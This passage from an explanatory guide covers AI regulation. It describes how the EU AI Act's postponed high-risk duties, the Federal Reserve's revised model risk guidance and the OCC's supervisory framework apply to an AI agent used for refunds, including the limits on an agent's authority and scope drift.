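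Most of the duties attached to these concepts apply to high-risk systems and are not yet in force. They were due on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. High-risk systems already on the market also have a grace period under the act, but they lose it if their design changes significantly.

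The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the stand-alone high-risk uses. Settling small refunds probably isn't one of them, even if the shop served customers in the EU. But if the shop began using the agent to decide who may pay in instalments, that could count as credit assessment. The shop would have changed the agent's intended purpose and might take on a provider's duties.

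### US guidance for banks

US bank regulators have long warned against using a model outside its intended purpose. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026, states that such use "introduces additional uncertainty and risk", and that even a sound and accurate model can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it. Before extending a model to a new use, a bank should consider further analysis of that use and review its controls. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which is criticism from experts independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get changes made. The shop could apply this by having someone who doesn't report to the agent's owner label the monthly sample.

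A footnote in this guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls for them. The guidance came with a notice from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In that notice, *Model Risk Management* (2026), regulators announced plans to request information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. By October, US regulators were asking banks what limits they place on agents and what stops an agent from exceeding its authority, according to sources in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

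On 4 November, the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a separate framework that does cover agents. Its title comes from the US government's new term for AI. The framework's first component is the system's defined purpose and permitted use. It ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure, not to technical sophistication. A simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

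The OCC's framework is for its own examiners. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* explains that it creates no new requirements and that banks do not have to assess themselves against it. But it shows what examiners may look for. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists authorised users, boundaries, escalation and "scope drift" among these items, and suggests that banks write an agent's boundaries in testable terms. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC also recognises that validating an agent once may not be enough if a model update, a new prompt or a supplier's change can alter its behaviour.
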